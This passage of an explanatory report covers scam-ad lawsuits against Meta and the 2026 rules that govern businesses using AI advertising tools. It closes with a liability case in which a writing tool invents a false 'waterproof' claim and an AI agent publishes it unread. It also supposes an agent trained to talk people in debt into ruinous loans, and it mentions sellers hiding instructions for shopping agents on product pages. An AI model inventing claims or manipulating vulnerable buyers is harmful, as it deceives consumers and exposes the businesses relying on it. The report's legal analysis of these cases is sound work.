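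The Consumer Federation of America sued Meta over scam ads in April 2026, and California's Santa Clara County did the same in May, according to Engadget's *Rhode Island sues Meta over its approach to scam ads*. In October, Rhode Island became the first state to sue.

Santa Clara wants restitution, damages and an order against unfair practices. According to Reuters' *California county sues Meta over scam ads*, the county also alleges that Meta let middlemen sell ad accounts that were protected from enforcement. CBS News' *Santa Clara County sues Meta in California* reports a claim that scam ads drive up small businesses' costs by flooding the ad auctions. This claim is unproven but plausible, since every extra bidder can raise the price the winner pays.

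Meta denies the accusations. In September it asked a court to dismiss a suit over scam ads, arguing that its terms don't promise the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026).

On 3 December 2026, the European Commission said in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* that millions of deceptive ads had been seen billions of times in the EU. According to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*, the Commission thinks that Meta didn't assess the risk properly or do enough to reduce it, and that the risk stayed much the same across four annual reports. A senior EU official called Meta's existing measures "easily circumventable" in Hindustan Times' *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads*.

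The Commission wants Meta to identify more reliably who is behind each ad and to make scams easier to report. Meta "firmly" rejects the findings and can still contest them. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its annual worldwide revenue, which exceeded $200 billion in 2025, according to the Associated Press's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*. The maximum fine is more than $12 billion. In 2024, Meta's staff expected penalties of up to $1 billion and noted that scam ads earned far more than that. A fine near the maximum would exceed those earnings.

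Meta says it removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Mint's *Why has Rhode Island sued Meta over scam ads* reports that Meta has also expanded advertiser verification and added two measures unrelated to advertising, warnings about suspicious friend requests and about WhatsApp device links. Meta had planned to cut the share of its revenue that comes from scams and banned goods to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 6% by the end of 2026. An updated figure for that share would be a much better measure of progress than the number of ads removed, which rises when scammers submit more of them.

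### Why advertisers stay

The platforms' best argument is that advertisers are free to leave and mostly don't. Digiday spoke to 13 agency executives about Google's new AI tools, and none said clients were withdrawing money because they couldn't see how the systems worked. Phil Case of the agency Max Connect Digital said his recent conversations with Google had been more open than ever.

An advertiser's decision to stay on a platform is weaker evidence of good results when the alternatives are poor. Suppose a shop makes $30,000 in gross profit each month from $20,000 of ads on one platform, and would make $22,000 by spending the same money on the next best one. The first platform could raise its prices or remove useful controls, costing the shop up to $8,000 a month, before the shop would gain by leaving. The shop also needs to know these figures to decide when to leave, and an advertiser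 that relies on reported conversions may overestimate what it would lose.

Agencies say they must accept the platforms' terms to reach people at all. Ryan Schuster of the agency Exverus said Google's new tools offer access to an emerging channel more than detailed information, and that the detail advertisers once got from search reports "is over". Katya Constantine, who runs DigiShopGirl Media, said Google had not yet provided a separate report on the ad space in its AI products. An advertiser can stop buying there, but no other company can sell it an ad inside Google's search results.

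Large buyers have had some success by leaving one product instead of the whole platform. In 2025 a marketer told Digiday that their agency was advising clients to abandon Performance Max, a shift of tens of millions of dollars. Case thinks agencies "forced Google's hand" on reporting, and Google restored several campaign controls in the same period. A shop that spends $5,000 a month doesn't have that leverage, but it can use the controls that larger advertisers obtained.

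## What the law requires of businesses that use these systems

A business can hand over the writing, targeting and buying of its ads, but it keeps most of the legal duties that come with them. Several rules changed in 2026, and this was the position in December:

| Rule | What it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Harmful manipulation | Since 2 February 2025 |
| New York General Business Law § 396-b | Artificial people in ads | Since 9 June 2026 |
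| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Telling people about AI and AI-made content | Since 2 August 2026, but since 2 December for marks added by older generative systems |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Human oversight of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 for uses such as targeted job ads, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Manipulative design, profiling and shopping agents | Proposed on 11 November 2026 and not yet law |

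### False claims that no employee wrote

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. Under the Commission's 1983 policy statement, an ad is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice, regardless of who wrote it or whether anyone meant to deceive. The advertiser also needs evidence for a factual claim before the ad runs. If a system generates a headline saying the shoe shop's boots keep feet dry for 12 hours, and the shop runs it when nobody has tested them, the shop has broken this rule even if the boots later pass a test.

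Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a practice is misleading if it is likely to change a buying decision and either contains false information or deceives the average consumer, even with accurate facts. Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the proposed Act would largely restate these tests. The tests would cover an ad that puts the correct price of sandals above a picture of more expensive boots.

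Taking care is not a complete defence. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), a case before the EU's Court of Justice, a tour operator's brochure said that certain hotels were available only through that company. The hotels had promised this in their contracts and then broken the promise. The court held that a misleading statement is unfair even if the business met the standard of professional care. A shop that carefully checked its writing tool but missed a false headline would be in a similar position.

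The FTC's best-known AI cases concern what companies said about their AI products. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 over its claims to offer a "robot lawyer". In August 2025, the FTC sued Air AI, which sold a conversational sales agent, over its promises about earnings and refunds.

The case of Rytr, a writing tool, is closer to the problem of invented claims. In 2024 the FTC alleged that Rytr could turn a few words into a detailed customer review with specifics unrelated to what the user had entered. It obtained an order that stopped the company from selling the review feature. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC set the order aside, saying the complaint had not established a violation. A business that publishes a fake review has a weaker defense, because a separate 2024 FTC rule bans fake reviews, which the FTC has said include AI-generated ones.

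### Disclosure under the EU AI Act

Article 50 divides its duties between providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them professionally. The provider of a sales agent must design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The provider of a generative tool must put a machine-readable mark in its output. The deployer must disclose when a picture, video or recording is a deep fake and label some kinds of text.

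Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) stresses that these duties apply whether or not a system is high-risk. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026 but gave only one extension under Article 50. According to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, providers with generative systems on the market before 2 August had four more months to add the marks. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small businesses, the limit is the lower of the two.

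In its guidelines of July 2026, the European Commission (2026) interprets the Act's definition of a deep fake broadly, to include realistic depictions of people who don't exist and realistic images of consumer goods. Content can count as a deep fake even if the deployer didn't intend to mislead anyone. The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission (2026) approved their content but postponed formal adoption until all the translations were ready.

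Bird & Bird's *When marketing meets GenAI* lists the guidelines' advertising examples. A real car on an AI-generated road needs no label as long as the ad doesn't mislead people about the car. Talking mice in a cheese ad don't need one because nobody would think they were real. But an AI-made picture that makes a product look better than it is counts as a deep fake. The shoe shop can therefore show its real boots on an artificial mountain, but it needs a label if the tool also makes the soles look thicker. The label wouldn't make the picture lawful, since customers would still get thinner soles than the ad showed.

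The duty to add machine-readable marks does not apply to standard editing, such as minor cropping and colour correction. Changes to a person's body shape or skin colour are not exempt under the Commission's guidelines, so a tool that altered models as Meta's did in Snag's ads would have to mark the result.

Who must add the visible label is less clear when a platform alters an ad without the advertiser's knowledge. The Act defines a deployer as someone who uses an AI system under their own authority. A retailer that switched on an image tool fits this definition, but one that didn't know the tool was on may not.

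Most ad text needs no label. Bird & Bird report that the guidelines exclude product descriptions that make no claims about subjects such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. Text that informs the public about these subjects may need a label, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The review must include checking the facts, so a spell-check or a manager's one-click approval of forty texts would not be enough.

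Under a voluntary code of practice published in June 2026, visual labels should contain the letters "AI", stand out from the background and appear at the start of a video. The Act allows less intrusive disclosure for evidently artistic or satirical works, but a purely commercial ad doesn't qualify.

### New York and India

New York requires advertisers to conspicuously disclose any "synthetic performer" they knowingly use in an ad, meaning a computer-made figure that looks like a human performer but not like any identifiable person. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025, and it sets penalties of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, according to Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026). Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) notes that using a synthetic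 performer triggers the duty even if the ad is otherwise truthful.

If Meta's tools add an artificial model to the shop's ad without telling the shop, it may not have the knowledge that the law requires for a violation. Customers may also be unable to sue. McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law* points out that the statute does not expressly allow customer lawsuits, which probably leaves enforcement to the state.

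Hilfer (2026) warns in *New York Regulates AI-Generated and Posthumous Images* that a presidential executive order has made it unclear whether federal law will override state rules like New York's. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so advertisers should comply with these rules unless Congress or a court overrides them.

The Advertising Standards Council of India (ASCI), the ad industry's self-regulatory body, has issued guidelines on disclosing AI in ads. The guidelines are not a statute, but India's cable television rules require TV ads to follow ASCI's code. Rohit Ohri, founder of Ohriginal, told the Financial Express that advertisers should disclose synthetic content in the cases ASCI specifies and wherever it could materially affect what consumers understand. He added that a label "cannot sanitise a false testimonial or an impossible product result". EU law treats labels the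 same way.

### Where the law requires human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people supervising it can understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the business using the system to assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

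These duties don't cover most marketing. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment systems, "in particular to place targeted job advertisements", but not ordinary product advertising. If the shop uses AI to decide who sees a job ad for a sales assistant, Article 14 will apply to that system from December 2027, but it won't apply to the boots campaign, whatever its budget.

It is less clear whether a general ad delivery system becomes high-risk whenever someone runs a job ad through it, because the classification depends on the use the provider intended. A platform with a separate category for job ads would struggle to argue that it never intended this use.

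In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. They also consider the Act's oversight rules a poor fit for agents, which companies design to work largely without people. Lawmakers postponed the rules because the technical standards and national authorities needed to apply them were not ready.

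Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, including explicit consent, but people must then be able to ask for human intervention. Article 22 already applies, and it isn't limited to high-risk AI.

Most ads do not have a "similarly significant" effect. European data protection authorities give the example of a fashion retailer's ads targeted at women aged 25 to 35 in the Brussels region. But they say that repeatedly showing ads for high-interest loans to someone the advertiser knows is in financial difficulty could have such an effect.

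Article 22 is more likely to cover decisions about credit than decisions about ads. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit score was itself an automated decision when a lender relied heavily on it. If the shop let customers pay in instalments and used an AI score to decide who got the offer, Article 22 might apply. Adding an employee who accepts every score wouldn't exempt the shop, because the authorities expect that person to have real power to change the decision.

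A different GDPR right, in Article 21, is more useful against ordinary marketing. Anyone can tell a business to stop using their personal data for direct marketing, including profiling for that purpose, and the business must stop, even if the person can't show any significant effect.

### Manipulation and profiling

Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans AI systems that harmfully exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

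The threshold of significant harm excludes most marketing, and the Act's introduction states that common, lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation. A pushy chatbot that persuades someone to buy €140 boots is very unlikely to meet the threshold, but an agent that identifies people in debt and talks them into ruinous loans might. The ban covers a technique's effect as well as its objective, so a company whose model learned to do this through training could not defend itself just by saying that it never instructed the model to do so.

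The Digital Services Act sets firmer limits on targeting. Article 26(3) bans online platforms from showing ads based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or sexual orientation. Article 28(2) bans them from showing ads based on profiling to people they know with reasonable certainty are minors. Both bans apply to the platform rather than the shop.

Automated delivery could come close to the first limit even if nobody chooses a sensitive category. The Court of Justice has held that data can be sensitive if it indirectly reveals a sensitive fact. A system that learned from browsing history to show diabetic footwear to the people most likely to buy it might in effect be profiling them by health.

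### Housing, job and credit ads

US discrimination law is strictest about ads for housing, jobs and credit, where missing an opportunity matters most. The Fair Housing Act prohibits housing ads that indicate a preference based on characteristics such as race, religion or sex, and other federal laws prohibit discrimination in hiring and lending. An advertiser who deliberately excludes a protected group from seeing a job or housing ad therefore takes an obvious legal risk.

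Liability is less certain if the advertiser doesn't restrict the audience and the platform's delivery system produces the kind of skew Ali and colleagues measured. Claims about such skew often rely on disparate impact, the principle that a neutral practice can be unlawful because it harms one group more than others. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. The order didn't abolish state laws or prevent private lawsuits.

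Platforms can also face claims over their own role in deciding who sees an ad. In *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), a California appeals court let a woman proceed with her claim that Facebook's tools had kept insurance ads from her because of her age and sex, but it did not decide whether Facebook had discriminated. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook's algorithm discriminated by sex in showing job ads, although the institute's judgments are not binding.

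### Calls made with an AI voice

The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that this includes AI-generated voices. A business therefore needs consent before using an AI voice to call someone's mobile phone, and FCC rules require written consent for sales calls.

People can sue for $500 per unlawful call, and courts can triple this if the violation was wilful. If the shop's agent called 200 builders on their mobiles without consent, the shop could owe $100,000, or up to $300,000 if a court increased the damages. The consent rule covers only calls a business makes, so an AI voice could still answer customers who ring the shop.

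In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that trial courts in civil cases don't have to accept the FCC's interpretation of this law. A court could therefore disagree with the FCC about AI voices, but a business would be unwise to count on that, because the statute's word "artificial" describes a synthetic voice so well.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have not yet taken positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the Act entered into force, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases.

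The proposed Digital Fairness Act would prohibit all traders, not only online platforms, from using manipulative interfaces. It would also extend the profiling bans to other traders, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026). In its impact assessment, the Commission had favoured a broader ban on personalised ads that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog found no such ban in the Act's article on targeted ads.

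Another part concerns agents that buy things for consumers. Users could let such an agent buy without asking each time. But William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that if the agent's provider is paid to propose a product, the agent would have to disclose this and get the user's confirmation. If the shoe shop paid a commission to have an agent recommend its boots, the agent couldn't buy them without asking the user first. William Fry also points out that the ban on manipulative interfaces doesn't mention sellers who hide instructions for an agent on a product page.

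### Who answers for an invented claim?

Suppose a platform's writing tool changes "suede boots" to "waterproof boots" in a shop's ad. An agency's AI agent accepts the change and publishes the ad at 9 p.m., and nobody at the shop or the agency reads it. By morning, 300 people have paid €140 each for boots that aren't waterproof.

| | Largely settled law | Left to contracts | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
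| Shop | It is responsible for a false claim in its own ad | Whether it can recover its losses from the others | Whether EU buyers can hold it to a claim it had no reasonable way of seeing |
| Agency | It can be liable for a false ad that it helped to publish | Whether it must check each ad or compensate the shop | Whether it should have known what its agent accepted |
| Platform | It has some protection for text that others supply | Whether the shop accepts responsibility for AI edits | Whether the protection covers text its own tool wrote |
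| Model provider | It has duties under the AI Act, but none to check each ad | What it promises business customers about accuracy | Whether it shares liability for a claim its model invented |

The shop is in the weakest position because it is the seller and the ad is its own. The tribunal in the Air Canada case took a similar view of a chatbot's mistake. EU sales law also requires goods to match public statements made by the seller or on its behalf, so the 300 customers could seek a remedy such as a replacement or a refund. The seller can avoid this duty by proving that it did not know of the statement and could not reasonably have known. That defence might help a shop whose platform wrote a different line for each viewer, but would be harder to use if the ad was in the shop's account all night.

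The FTC holds an agency liable if it took part in a deceptive ad and knew, or should have known, that it was deceptive. In 2018 the agency Marketing Architects agreed to pay $2 million over radio ads for weight-loss products. The agency in the boots example can't shift the blame to its AI agent, because the agent is not a legal person. The agency might argue that it had no reason to suspect the word "waterproof", but its decision to let software publish claims no one had read weakens that argument. In the EU, the current directive already covers anyone acting on a trader's behalf, and A&O Shearman's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) lists advertising agencies among the businesses the new Act would cover.

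The platform's liability is the least certain. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from many claims over content that someone else provided. It doesn't protect a company that helped create the unlawful content, and here the platform's tool supplied the false word. In June 2024 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss Australian businessman Andrew Forrest's suit against Meta over scam ads that used his image, partly because the two sides disputed whether Meta's ad tools had helped shape the ads.

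In *Google France* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice said that Google's role in drafting an ad's commercial message was relevant to whether it could qualify for the legal protection given to companies that only host content. A tool that writes the message itself seems further from hosting than anything in that case.

Meta's terms on AI edits bind a shop that accepts them, but they can't take away its customers' rights or stop a regulator from investigating Meta, because neither the customers nor the regulator agreed to them.

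If the platform built the model, the platform and the model provider are the same company. If it licensed the model, the developer may never have seen the ad or the boots. The FTC's retreat in the Rytr case makes federal action against such a developer less likely, at least for now. In 2025 the European Commission also abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability. More broadly, responsibility is split among companies that each know only part of what happened, which Gardhouse and colleagues call the "many-hands problem".

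Article 36 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would partly address this. It would let a business held liable for an unfair online practice recover from partners whose conduct contributed to it. According to William Fry, the proposal's introduction expressly connects this right to third-party software and algorithms. To use the right, the shop would need records showing which company's tool added the word "waterproof".
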